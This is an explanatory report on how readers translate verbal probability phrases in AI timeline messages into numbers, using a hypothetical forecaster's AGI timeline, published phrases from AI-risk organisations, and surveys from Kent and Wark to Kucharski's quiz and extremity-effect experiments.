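# How audiences read verbal probability phrases in AI timeline messages

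## What an AI timeline phrase claims

An AI timeline is a person's beliefs about when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level. The most debated level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ and some forecasters prefer another milestone. Because nobody knows the date, the best way to express a timeline is to give the probability that AI will reach the level by each of several dates, such as the end of 2028 and the end of 2030.

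Organisations that work on the risks of AI rarely print such a list when they write to donors, students or possible recruits. They write that AGI may plausibly come within a few years, or that there is a serious chance of it this decade. These are verbal probability phrases, which express in words how likely something is. Intelligence analysts call them "words of estimative probability", and have worried about them since 1951, when Sherman Kent found that his colleagues attached very different odds to the same phrase. A reader has to infer a number and a date from such a phrase, and may expect AGI earlier or later than the writer does.

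### A spread of probability over dates

A hypothetical forecaster writes down her timeline in December 2026. For each year, she gives the cumulative probability that AGI will have arrived by the end of that year. Subtracting the previous year's figure gives the probability that it arrives in that year alone.

| Year | AGI by the end of the year | AGI in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
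| 2028 | 10% | 6% |
| 2029 | 20% | 10% |
| 2030 | 28% | 8% |
| 2031 | 34% | 6% |
| 2032 | 39% | 5% |
| 2033 | 43% | 4% |
| 2034 | 47% | 4% |
| 2035 | 50% | 3% |
| 2036 | 52% | 2% |

The missing 48% covers every year after 2036, and also the possibility that AGI never comes.

People who want a single year usually pick the mode or the median. The mode is the most likely year, the one with the highest figure in the right-hand column, which for her is 2029. The median is the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, which for her is 2035. Both years come from the same beliefs. They are six years apart because AGI cannot arrive before now but can arrive very late, which gives her probabilities an early hump and a long tail. Neither year is likely on its own, since she gives 2029 a 10% chance and 2035 only 3%. A bare year in print, such as the one in the title of the 2025 scenario *AI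 2027*, leaves the reader to guess whether it is a mode, a median or something else.

She has even more freedom with words. She can write that AGI could arrive by 2030, which she thinks is 28% likely, and also that it probably won't (72%). 80,000 Hours (2025), a non-profit that gives career advice, made a similar pair of statements in a June 2025 newsletter. It repeated its argument that "AGI could be here by 2030" and two sentences later granted "a good chance that AGI won't be here by 2030". Both statements are true if the probability is 28%, but also if it is 10% or 40%, so readers can't work out the exact number from them.

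Forecasters disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* put the median year at 2047 for superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and slightly later for experts, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%. The gap is partly due to different definitions. The institute defines AGI as beating a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while 80,000 Hours defines it as doing "almost all cognitive tasks better than humans". *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, rates none of them as especially reliable.

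### Six phrases in print

The messages that donors, students and recruits read are much less detailed than the forecaster's table. The earliest of the six examples below, Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), explained why Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, planned to make AI risk a major priority. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) invited researchers to join a new safety team. *The Foundation Layer* is a report for philanthropists. The careers charity 80,000 Hours wrote *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) to tell its users why it would now concentrate on AI, and *Why AGI could be here soon* as a primer for people considering a change of career.

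| Source and date | Wording | Number attached |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, May 2016 | "a nontrivial likelihood of transformative AI within the next 20 years" | at least 10% |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | superintelligence: "we believe it could arrive this decade" | none |
| 80,000 Hours, strategy post, March 2025 | "it's plausible that frontier AI companies will develop AGI by 2030" | none |
| *The Foundation Layer*, online by April 2026 | "a meaningful chance" of AI that can do everything humans can "in just a few years" | none in the sentence |
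| 80,000 Hours, primer, online in July 2026 | the chance of an AGI-driven technological explosion before 2030 is "high enough to act on" | none |
| 80,000 Hours, article, October 2026 | "a serious argument to be made for AGI by 2030" | well above 10% before 2030; above 50% by 2035 |

Each writer has pressed an event, a date and a probability into one clause, and a reader can go wrong on any of them.

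Readers can easily overlook the event because several of these milestones sound alike. Karnofsky's transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant it to be looser than AGI, because a system that greatly sped up science could qualify while lacking many human abilities. A donor who replaces it with AGI therefore applies Karnofsky's 10% to a harder target. A reader who remembers OpenAI's sentence as being about AGI makes the opposite mistake and substitutes an easier target, since a footnote explains that the company chose superintelligence over AGI "to stress a much higher capability level". The primer's event, an explosion of technology driven by AGI, requires AGI and then something more.

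Some time phrases are more precise than others. Twenty years from May 2016 is May 2036, which leaves little to dispute. "This decade" and "a few years" have no agreed end, and a journalist may supply one. For example, Gupta's *OpenAI to Build a Specialized Team in the Next 4 Years* reported that superintelligence "can arrive by 2030".

Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours described AGI by 2030 as "plausible" on its strategy page. It now uses the same word for AGI "within the next decade". In a footnote, 80,000 Hours explains that it still finds arrival by 2030 plausible but now considers arrival between 2030 and 2035 more likely, with a probability below 50% for each period. The organisation therefore uses "plausible" both for an outcome it considers less likely than not (AGI by 2030) and for arrival within a longer window, whose probability is the sum of the two periods' probabilities and could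 well exceed 50%.

Karnofsky is the exception in carefully defining the probability he means. By "nontrivial likelihood" he means a probability he believes is at least 10%, and he is fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would agree. He is highly confident that such an investigation would put it at 1% or more. The 1% figure is his view of how far his estimate might fall after that investigation, not a competing forecast. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the companion post that argued for funding the field, repeats both percentages.

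Even so, "at least 10%" is a minimum, and a person who thought the true figure was 40% could agree with it. Open Philanthropy also used different phrases for the same figure. On another page it wrote of "a reasonable chance" of such a transition "in the next several decades", with a footnote that again gives at least 10% by 2036. Many readers probably take a reasonable chance to be higher than a nontrivial one, but the number is the same. The footnote also covers a shorter period than the sentence does.

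Two of the later phrases are hardly probability claims. "High enough to act on" expresses a decision. The chance needed to justify acting depends on the stakes, and someone who thinks the outcome would be catastrophic may reasonably act on a 5% chance. A reader who doesn't know the writer's threshold can't tell what probability the writer has in mind. "A serious argument" is a judgment of the reasoning, and someone can find an argument serious and still think its conclusion unlikely.

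The October 2026 article, at least, goes on to give numbers: very roughly, 40% for a fast scenario in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years, 30% for a medium one before 2036, and 30% for everything else. These estimates assume no major pause in development, a condition that a short phrase would leave out. The author adds that the figures "can easily move around by 25 percentage points depending on the day". They also seem to conflict with the strategy page's footnote, which rates 2030 to 2035 as more likely than the years before. The scenarios and periods do not match exactly, and one person's estimate may differ from an organisation's, but a reader who wants to know what 80,000 Hours means by "plausible" can find more than one answer on its site.

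### How researchers measure a reading

The rest of this report distinguishes the writer's number, which is the probability the writer assigns to an event happening by a given date, from the reader's number, which is the probability the reader takes from the phrase. Researchers have to ask readers for their number, and the answers depend a good deal on how they ask.

The most common method is to ask for a number. In a typical item from Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, the participant reads "It is possible that the battery will last 2 hours" and marks the probability on a scale from 0% to 100%. When they gave a similar sentence about a laptop battery to 43 Norwegian psychology students, the mean answer was 52.6% for "possible" and 92.1% for "certain". The mean for "possible" hides how much the answers varied. The standard deviation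 was 17.9 points, so if the answers were roughly bell-shaped, about a third of the students answered below 35% or above 70%.

The printed question is how probable the outcome is, but the students had to estimate the probability that a speaker would have in mind. For laptop batteries, the two questions probably get similar answers, since hardly anyone has prior views on the battery. For AGI, the answers can differ, because a sceptic may understand that a writer means 30% but privately believe 2%. The reader's number, as defined above, is the 30%.

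Researchers can also ask for the lowest and highest probabilities that the phrase could stand for. If a reader answers "15% to 60%" for "plausible", the range shows how vague the word is to her, which a single answer of 35% would not. The range doesn't show where within it she would place her best guess.

People who are uneasy with percentages may do better comparing phrases in pairs. The researcher shows two phrases, say "a chance by 2030" and "a serious chance by 2030", and asks which one conveys the higher probability. Enough comparisons put the phrases in order but don't show what probability each one conveys, so "a serious chance" could top the list at 30% or at 80%. Another method pairs a phrase with two probabilities and asks which of them it fits better. Repeating this many times yields a curve of how well the phrase fits each point on the probability scale, but it requires long sessions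 for every participant.

The last method reverses the task. Juanchich and her colleagues showed 50 online participants a bar chart of how long a sample of batteries had lasted, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, with most near the middle, and asked them to complete the sentence "It is possible that the battery will last … hours". The participants did the same for a diet and for shrinking jeans. In the three cases, 73% to 77% of them gave the highest value on the chart, although few items in the sample had reached it.

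When people translate "possible" into a number, they give one near 50%, but when they pick an outcome to go with "possible", they choose a rare one. A claim about what the word means is therefore incomplete unless it states which method was used. People who translate a phrase know only the phrase, as a reader does, while people who complete a sentence from a chart have seen the whole spread of outcomes and are choosing what to say about it, which is closer to the writer's job.

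All four methods would also work for AI timelines, though researchers have mostly used them on subjects such as weather, medicine and consumer products. Researchers could draw the right-hand column of the forecaster's table as a bar chart and ask people to complete "AGI could arrive in …". Some might choose 2029, the year with the tallest bar, and others 2027, the earliest year on the chart. A second group could then read the completed sentences without the chart and say what probability each one conveyed to them.

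### Overstated imminence

Imminence is overstated at date d when the reader's probability that an event will happen by then, R(d), is higher than the writer's probability for the same event and date, W(d). The size of the overstatement is R(d) − W(d), in percentage points.

Suppose the forecaster writes "AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030", meaning that she sees a 28% chance of it arriving by the end of that year. A reader who takes the sentence to mean 50% overestimates her probability by 22 percentage points. Another reader, who takes "could plausibly" as a polite way of saying "don't count on it" and infers 15%, underestimates it by 13 points.

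A reader can also overstate a forecast by misreading its date or its event. Suppose the forecaster writes that there is about a 28% chance of AGI within a few years, again meaning by the end of 2030, and a reader takes "a few years" to end in 2028. He reads the percentage correctly, but he thinks she gives AGI a 28% chance by the end of 2028 when she gives it 10%, an overstatement of 18 points. Similarly, if she writes about AGI and he pictures superintelligence, he may apply her 28% to something she considers much less likely by that date.

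Whether readers understand her forecast is separate from whether it is accurate. A reader who took her sentence to mean 50% would have misread her even if AGI arrived in 2028, and all her readers could understand her perfectly even if she were badly wrong about AI.

The definition requires the probability the writer had in mind, which limits what anyone can conclude from published phrases. Karnofsky gives a minimum, so a reader who took "nontrivial likelihood" to mean 5% certainly read him too low, but it is unclear whether a reader who took it to mean 30% was right. The footnote on 80,000 Hours' strategy page gives a rough maximum, so a reader who takes "plausible" by 2030 to mean 60% overstates what the organisation believes. OpenAI attached no probability to "could arrive this decade", so nobody can say whether its readers' estimates were too high or too low. An experimenter can avoid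 this problem by fixing the writer's belief in advance, as with the invented forecaster, and showing participants only the phrase.

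## How far readers disagree about the number

Readers of a forecast seldom get to ask the writer what probability he had in mind. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the estimate's writers, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that this startled the chairman, who, like his staff, had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

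Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. These people were the writers, and Kent gives no figure for the readers at the State Department. The story also rests on a handful of people (the Board began with eight members) and on Kent's memory nearly fourteen years later. It is good evidence that people can work on a sentence together and still mean very different things by it, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

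The Board's answers also show that a group of writers may not have a single number in mind. A reader who took "serious possibility" to mean 50% would have understated Kent's forecast by 15 points and overstated his most sceptical colleague's by 30. The estimate was the twenty-ninth from the Office of National Estimates, and Kent began to wonder whether the Board had spent five months agreeing on wording without agreeing on the odds. Staff at an AI organisation who settle on "plausible" or "a serious chance" at a meeting could also disagree about the odds, and nobody would know until someone asked each of them for a number.

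Kent blamed the disagreement over "serious possibility" on the adjective. Strictly speaking, "possible" covers everything between impossible and certain. Any of the ten horses at a starting gate may possibly win, he wrote, even one with three legs. In ordinary speech, people also use the word for low odds, somewhere below 40, 30 or 20%. A writer who adds "serious" wants the reader to assume higher odds, but doesn't say how much higher or from what starting point. Kent therefore wanted analysts to use "possible" without modifiers, and only when they had no basis for giving odds. He also suspected that writers liked phrases such as "serious possibility" because they sound definite without committing anyone to a claim.

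Not everyone adopted his rule. He wanted to suppress "distinct possibility", among other phrases, but the American national security adviser Jake Sullivan used it on the eve of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### "Serious possibility" and "good chance"

Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, put Kent's question to a much larger group. The survey dates to about 1964, since Kent refers to Wark's article as the one printed directly after his own. Wark sent a questionnaire to analysts at the State Department, the Defense Intelligence Agency and five CIA offices, and a simplified version to policy staff in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. He received replies from 240 analysts and 63 policy officers. The first part of the questionnaire listed 41 expressions without context.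 For each, respondents chose a percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, or marked that no number was suitable.

Wark counted a phrase as having a consensus if at least 70% of respondents came within 10 points of the most common answer. This test is fairly generous, because one official could answer 60% and another 80% and both could still count towards the consensus. The table shows the results for some of the phrases. A dash means that Wark did not ask the policy officers about that phrase.

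| Phrase | Most common answer, analysts | Most common answer, policy officers | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 90% | 99% | 94% |
| Likely | 70% | – | 83% | – |
| Good chance | 70% | 70% | 81% | 81% |
| Better than even chance | 60% | 60% | 78% | 87% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 70% | 49% | 55% |
| Could | 50% | 50% | 60% | 56% |
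| Possibly | 50% | 50% | 53% | 51% |
| Some slight chance | 10% | 10% | 77% | 79% |

"Serious possibility" fails the test badly, with only about half of each group near the most common answer. The analysts' answers also had two peaks, so they were split between two readings. On Wark's graph of the phrase, what he calls the significant range runs from 25% to 95%.

Policy officers generally gave lower figures than analysts, which fits what happened to Kent in 1951. An exception was "serious possibility", the phrase that started the argument, for which the policy officers' most common answer was 10 points higher than the analysts'. A correction based on the general pattern would have gone in the wrong direction for that phrase.

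Wark ran the survey informally, and he admitted that supervisors' attitudes or colleagues comparing answers could have biased it. He also suspected that some officials who disliked putting numbers on words had not replied. Comparing answers would make respondents seem to agree more than they did, so the true disagreement may have been larger than the survey found.

Wark's list did not include "a serious chance", and officials responded differently to the two phrases closest to it. They disagreed widely about "serious possibility", but about four in five put "good chance" between 60% and 80%. The noun may explain the difference, because people are used to counting chances ("one chance in ten") but not possibilities. The adjective may explain it just as well. "Good" describes the size of a chance, while "serious" can describe its size or how much attention it deserves, and even an unlikely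 disaster can deserve a lot of attention. Wark could have separated these explanations by also asking about "a serious chance" and "a good possibility".

So the survey can't show whether readers would agree on a number for "a serious chance", but it gives better evidence about the typical answer. The most common answers for both neighbouring phrases were 60% or 70%, and it would be surprising if those for "a serious chance" were much lower. A typical reader therefore probably takes it to mean that the event is more likely than not. This inference relies on similar phrases and on the answers of American officials in the 1960s, whose work gave them reason to think about odds.

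### What newer surveys add

In 2018, Andrew and Michael Mauboussin reported a survey of about 1,700 people. As Collins (2018) recounts in *How likely is "likely"?*, the middle 90% of answers for "real possibility" ran from 20% to 80%, the same range Kent had heard from his Board. For "likely" they ran from 55% to 90%, and even for "always" they ran from 90% to 100%. Women tended to give higher probabilities than men.

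The survey stayed open, and its figures have changed slightly. *Confidence* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2023) gives 25% to 85% for "real possibility", a range just as wide. *Probabilities and Payoffs* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2025) reports that more than 3,000 people had taken part, and that the middle 90% of answers for "might happen" ranged from 10% to 70%.

According to Collins, respondents estimated what percentage of the time an event that was, say, "likely" would happen, which is not quite the question that matters for AI timelines. Some of the spread in their answers may therefore come from how much they trust forecasters rather than what they think the word means.

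Adam Kucharski asked a more direct question in *CAPphrase* (2026). Participants in his online quiz first compared pairs of phrases, then gave a number from 0 to 100% for each of 19 phrases, shown in random order. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, tabulated the answers of all 5,174 participants. The range in the table below runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the answers.

| Phrase | Median | 10th–90th percentile | Width in points |
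|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 5% | 1–20% | 19 |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% | 25 |
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% | 45 |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% | 45 |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% | 0 |
| Better than even | 60% | 51–65% | 14 |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% | 55 |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% | 25 |
| Very good chance | 80% | 70–90% | 20 |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% | 9 |

Readers disagreed much more about "realistic possibility" than about "better than even", although both phrases had a median of 60%. Nearly all readers gave answers within a few points of each other for "better than even". For "realistic possibility", one in ten answered 25% or lower and another one in ten answered 80% or higher. Its standard deviation of 20.5 points was the largest of all 19 phrases and about twice that of "likely" (10.3).

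Kucharski points out in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that in Britain "realistic possibility" officially means a 40–50% chance. If a British official uses the phrase correctly with people like the quiz-takers, the median reader will overestimate the intended probability by 10 to 20 points, and some readers will be off by 30 or more in either direction.

These figures are a little less exact than they look. Kucharski reports that more than half of the answers were multiples of 10 and almost a third ended in 5, so a five-point gap between two phrases may only reflect rounding. Some participants probably also misread a phrase, such as by taking "highly unlikely" for "highly likely". Kucharski removes such errors by dropping answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's mean, but they remain in Thimons's table. A few of them can noticeably inflate a standard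 deviation but hardly move the 10th and 90th percentiles, so the percentiles are a safer guide to how far readers disagree.

Most of the phrases that AI organisations favour have wide ranges in the table. "Could happen", which is close to OpenAI's claim that superintelligence "could arrive this decade", has a range of 45 points. Readers agree much more about phrases at the ends of the scale and at exactly 50%, but a person who is unsure when AGI will come can rarely use "almost certain" or "remote chance" honestly.

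### Stable averages, scattered individuals

The typical answers in Wark's survey and Kucharski's are close, even though the surveys were sixty years apart and had very different respondents. In both, the typical answer was 20% for "unlikely" and 60% for "better than even". "Likely" was 70% in Wark's survey and 75% in Kucharski's. In Kucharski's survey, "almost certain" was 5 points above Wark's "almost certainly", and "might happen" was 10 points below Wark's "might". Wark reported the most common answer and Thimons the median, so differences this small may not reflect any change in the language.

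A writer can predict quite well how a large audience, such as 50,000 newsletter subscribers, will interpret "likely" on average. She can't predict how a single donor or foundation will interpret it, and for phrases like "realistic possibility" her guess could easily be off by 20 or 30 percentage points.

The usual demographic categories don't help much either in predicting what number a reader will give. Kucharski compared participants by age, education, country and English background. All else equal, Americans gave estimates about 1.03 times as high as Britons did, and people aged 55 to 64 gave estimates about 0.97 times as high as people aged 35 to 44. For "likely", those differences come to two or three percentage points, and most of the disagreement is between people with similar demographics.

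The participants were an unusual group, however, because they chose to take a quiz about probability words. About three quarters of those who named a country lived in Britain or the United States, and Thimons describes the sample as highly educated. In those respects they may resemble AI safety donors more than the general public does. They are a poor match for students, since only 160 of the 5,174 said they were under 25. People who enjoy such a quiz have probably thought about probability more than most. If so, the public may disagree even more than they did, though nobody can confirm that from the quiz alone.

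The quiz-takers also saw the phrases without a speaker, event or date. Real readers see "a serious chance" in a sentence about AGI from an organisation that may want their money, usually with no other probability phrases to compare it with. Quiz-takers saw 19 phrases in one sitting, so they could compare "very good chance" with "likely" and place it slightly higher. This probably made their answers more consistent than their everyday readings.

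Wark ran a small test of whether context helps readers agree. He took 17 sentences from real intelligence documents, changed the names of people and countries, and asked respondents what probability each sentence expressed. The most common answers were within 10 percentage points of those for the same expressions on their own. Agreement hardly improved in the comparison most relevant here. 53% of analysts were near the most common answer for "possibly" on its own, compared with 56% for a sentence that began "It is possible that". Each expression appeared in only one sentence, and some respondents may have answered from their own knowledge of the countries involved. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that readers who disagree about a phrase in a quiz will agree more once they see it in a sentence.

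### Why writers don't notice

Kent's Board had completed twenty-nine estimates before a chance conversation revealed the disagreement. Brun and Teigen (1988), in *Verbal probabilities*, measured how much people underestimate such disagreement. They asked medical doctors to give, for each of 14 verbal phrases, a range of probabilities wide enough to cover 90% of other doctors' interpretations. On average, the ranges covered less than 65%.

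Auditors did slightly worse. Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1994) found that auditors' 90% ranges covered only 56% of their colleagues' estimates, averaged over 23 phrases.

Part of this may be general overconfidence, unrelated to the words themselves. People give ranges that are too narrow on all sorts of questions, and they are too sure of single answers as well. Mauboussin and Callahan report that when participants in a true-or-false test were completely certain of an answer, they were right only 77% of the time. The doctors might have been as overconfident about an unrelated fact, such as the length of the Nile. Whatever the cause, a writer who expects some disagreement among readers still doesn't allow for enough of it.

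She also gets very little feedback that could correct her. A donor who reads "a serious chance" as 70% has no reason to mention it, because that is what the phrase means to him. He may nod, repeat the phrase to his co-trustees and make a grant, but a donor who read it as 25% might do the same. Even a long conversation can leave the misunderstanding uncorrected if both of them keep using the phrase. The policy chairman found out only because he asked for odds.

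The doctors and auditors were guessing about members of their own profession, who shared their training and jargon. A forecaster who works with AI researchers but writes for philanthropists or undergraduates has a harder guess to make. She is unlikely to do better, although no one seems to have tested this with the kind of phrase she uses.

### One phrase, three readers

Suppose the forecaster writes to a foundation's three trustees that there is "a serious chance" of AGI this decade. She takes the decade to end with 2029 and puts the probability of AGI by then at 20%. Nobody has surveyed how people read "a serious chance", so the trustees' readings below are the 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile for "realistic possibility" in Kucharski's quiz.

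The reader with the low estimate takes her to mean 25%, which is 5 points above her forecast. That is close enough for almost any purpose, and he would make much the same decision if he saw her whole table of dates.

The middle reader takes her to mean 60%, when she means 20%. He thinks she expects AGI before 2030, but in her own table the cumulative probability doesn't reach 50% until 2035. This misreading could lead him to decide that a ten-year research fellowship would finish too late to matter.

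The high reader, at 80%, reverses the forecaster's odds, since she gives an 80% chance that AGI will *not* arrive this decade. The three readers can sit through a board meeting, agree that the forecaster sees a serious chance, and vote on that basis, even though each has a different number in mind. They are much like Kent's colleagues, except that Kent's colleagues wrote the phrase they interpreted differently.

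All three readers overstate her forecast because 20% lies below nearly all the readings. About nine quiz-takers in ten gave "realistic possibility" 25% or more, so if people read "a serious chance" the same way, about nine in ten will think AGI is closer than she does. If she had meant 65%, as Kent did in 1951, the low reader would have understated her forecast by 40 points and the middle reader by 5, while the high reader would have overstated it by 15. AI seems closer when a writer with a fairly low probability in mind picks a phrase that most people place higher, not simply because readers disagree.

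Closer agreement among the trustees would not make them read her correctly either. If the noun matters more than the adjective and people read "a serious chance" as Wark's officials read "a good chance", most of the trustees will answer between 60% and 80%, which overstates her forecast by 40 to 60 points. She is better off with the scattered readings, because the low reader gets her forecast nearly right.

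In Kucharski's quiz, "unlikely" had a median of exactly 20%, so it seems to be the ordinary phrase that best fits her belief. A safety organisation would probably be reluctant to tell donors that AGI this decade is unlikely, and not only because of fundraising. In a footnote, Kent considered an analyst who sees a 30% chance of something important. Kent thought that an analyst who called it unlikely would probably sound far more dismissive than he intended, because such a chance is highly significant. Kent advised using a few more words to describe it.

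## What readers take from "could", "possible" and "plausibly"

A writer who finds "unlikely" too dismissive for a 10% or 20% chance can write instead that AGI "could" arrive by a given date. That sentence is true at any probability above zero, but readers still infer a probability from it. Experiments on climate, batteries and jeans suggest that people often use words like "could" for outcomes much less likely than readers will assume.

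### The extremity effect

Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle (2018), in *It can become 5 °C warmer*, showed participants graphs and written projections of global warming, sea-level rise and other climate-related changes. In all five experiments, people used "can" for the highest available values, however improbable, a pattern psychologists call the extremity effect. It appeared in Norwegian and in English, and also with "possible", "could" and "may". Yet participants also believed that an outcome that "can" happen has a substantial chance of happening. The researchers warned that these two tendencies together could lead to serious misunderstandings.

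The misunderstanding arises when a writer uses "can" for an unlikely extreme and a reader takes it to mean something more probable. Teigen (2023), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reports that people who see a battery chart like the one described earlier say that a battery *will* last 1.5 hours and that it *can* last 3.5. In charts of this kind, only 5 to 10% of the batteries reach the top value. A reader who hasn't seen the chart and takes "can" to mean roughly an even chance therefore overestimates the probability by a factor of five to ten.

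The same person can use "possible" for an unlikely outcome and then overestimate that outcome's probability. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, describe an earlier climate study in which participants completed a forecast of how far the sea could possibly rise. They chose 45 cm, which accounted for 10% of the outcomes on the chart, and then put the chance of that rise at 50%. A gap of 40 percentage points can therefore open between a writer and a reader who use the words the same way. A forecaster who rereads her own newsletter a year later, without her table of dates, might misread it too. Jenkins and colleagues found in 2018 that people at all levels of numeracy preferred extreme values equally, so weak numeracy doesn't explain the effect.

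A better explanation is that people asked for a "possible" value think they are being asked for the upper limit. In the 2013 experiment with batteries, a diet and jeans, Juanchich and colleagues also let participants add "at least", "up to", "around" or "exactly" to the value they had chosen. For "possible", 72 to 80% of the additions were "up to". For "certain", where most people had picked the lowest value on the chart, 75 to 79% were "at least". On this account, the writer sensibly means that batteries last up to 3.5 hours but leaves out "up to", so the reader takes 3.5 hours as a forecast.

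The charts in the early experiments were all bell-shaped, so the top value was both the most extreme and one of the rarest. To separate extremeness from rarity, Juanchich and her colleagues drew charts that rose, fell or formed a U. The shape made a slight difference, but participants still tended to pair "possible" with the maximum. This tendency disappeared when the researchers replaced the words with a numerical probability, such as "around a 10% chance". A forecaster choosing a date to go with "a 10% chance" looks for one with that probability, rather than the date at the edge of the chart that she would choose for "could".

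### Which end of a timeline

No one seems to have run these experiments on AI timelines, so applying the effect to arrival dates is an inference. It also needs an extra argument, because the "topmost" value on a timeline is the latest date, as in "AGI could take until 2090", while the concern is that early dates will alarm donors.

There are good reasons to expect readers to connect "could" with the earliest date instead. A battery that lasts 3.5 hours has also lasted 1.5 hours, so the highest value is the most informative. For arrival dates, the earliest is the boldest claim, because if AGI arrives by 2028, it has also arrived by 2030 and by 2035. Her forecast also has no natural last date, since she puts nearly half of her probability on AGI arriving after 2036 or never.

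People also seem to pick whichever limit of a range the listener cares about. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen describe a 2014 experiment in which participants said what a flat "could" cost to rent. They chose the highest price when talking to someone who wanted to let a flat, and most chose the lowest when talking to someone looking for one. A student deciding whether to spend five years on a doctorate wants to know how soon AGI might come, so a writer addressing that student has a reason to give the early limit. Someone writing to reassure nervous pension fund managers might use "could" for a late one.

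The closest evidence is on completion times for business projects, which Juanchich and colleagues list among the subjects on which researchers have found the extremity effect. A completion time resembles AGI's arrival date, but a project, unlike AGI, has a plan and usually a deadline.

If the effect carries over, our forecaster will tend to write "could" about 2027 or 2028 rather than 2029, her most likely single year, or 2035, her median. For dates, the natural counterpart of "up to" is "as early as". A reader who sees "as early as 2028" learns that she is naming a limit, but if she writes only "by 2028", he may think she expects AGI around then.

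The forecaster could give a range, say 2028 to 2045, instead of a single year. Most readers probably wouldn't fix on 2028, but some would. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) reviews studies in which people saw a range of possible values for a risk. In one, 8 to 12% of participants thought values near the ends were more likely than those near the middle. In another, 22% focused on the highest value. In a later study, fewer people thought the ends were more likely when the range came with a picture and a description of a bell-shaped distribution. The forecaster's timeline isn't bell-shaped, but she could still show readers where most of the probability lies.

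### The break-even point

Suppose the forecaster writes "AGI could arrive by 2028", meaning her 10%. In Kucharski's quiz, the median answer for "could happen" was 40%. If the typical reader applies that number to her sentence, he overstates her forecast by 30 points. In general, the overstatement for date d is

R(d) − W(d) = 40% − W(d),

which is positive when the writer's number is below 40% and negative when it is above. The table applies the formula to the same sentence with different dates.

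| "AGI could arrive by …" | Writer's number | Typical reader's number | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 40% | +30 points |
| 2029 | 20% | 40% | +20 points |
| 2030 | 28% | 40% | +12 points |
| 2032 | 39% | 40% | +1 point |
| 2033 | 43% | 40% | −3 points |
| 2035 | 50% | 40% | −10 points |

Her break-even point falls between the end of 2032 and the end of 2033. If she writes that AGI "could" arrive by an earlier date, the typical reader will think it is closer than she does, and if she names a later date, the reader will think it is further away. Someone who gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2030 but writes that it "could" arrive by then makes it sound 30 percentage points less likely than they believe.

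Judging by the spread of answers in the quiz, about nine in ten readers would guess too high if the writer meant 10%, and about nine in ten would guess too low if the writer meant 70%. If the writer meant 28%, whether the guess is too high or too low depends much more on the reader.

The 40% figure is also less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. Wark's officials most often answered 50% for "could", which would move the forecaster's break-even point to the end of 2035. A larger problem is that the table assumes the reader gives "could" the same probability for every date. Real readers know that AGI is harder to achieve by 2028 than by 2035, and they may lower their estimate for the earlier date. A reader who took "could" to mean 25% for 2028 would overstate the forecaster's probability by only 15 points. To find out how much readers adjust, researchers would have to show different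 groups the same sentence with different years.

The extremity effect predicts which row of the table a writer will choose. If she saves "could" for the most extreme date, she uses it where her own probability is lowest and the overstatement is largest.

### When writers choose their own words

In the experiments that showed the extremity effect, researchers gave participants a word and asked them to supply the value, whereas a newsletter writer chooses both. When Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen let people choose both in 2023, the effect mostly disappeared.

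In their first experiment, 114 British residents saw the battery chart and one for shrinking jeans. They filled two blanks in a sentence of the form "It is … that the battery will last for … hours", one with a probability phrase and the other with a value. Only 15% of the sentences contained an extreme value, although the researchers had expected participants to choose them. Most participants described the middle of the chart, which was also the most common outcome. The researchers discarded 26% of the battery sentences and 31% of the jeans sentences because they made no sense. But three further experiments, with answers chosen from a list, lopsided charts and ranges instead of single values, gave the same result.

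These participants still overestimated the probability of the outcome they had chosen. The preference for extremes therefore seems specific to words such as "possible" and "can", while overestimation may also occur with other words. For example, people associate "likely" with a value in the middle of a distribution, and they overestimate the probability of that value too.

The researchers tested whether part of this overestimation might be justified. If "the battery will last 2 hours" means *at least* 2 hours, the statement also covers every longer duration and deserves a higher probability. Only a minority read the predictions as limits, and those who did gave no higher probabilities. In AI timelines, using "by" reduces this ambiguity, because "by 2028" already includes every earlier year.

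These results suggest that a writer's starting point affects which date she gives. If she starts with her beliefs and tries to summarize them fairly, she will probably describe the middle of her timeline, perhaps by writing that AGI is most likely in the early 2030s. But if she starts with the usual opening, "AGI could arrive by …", she will likely complete it with an early date, as the earlier participants did.

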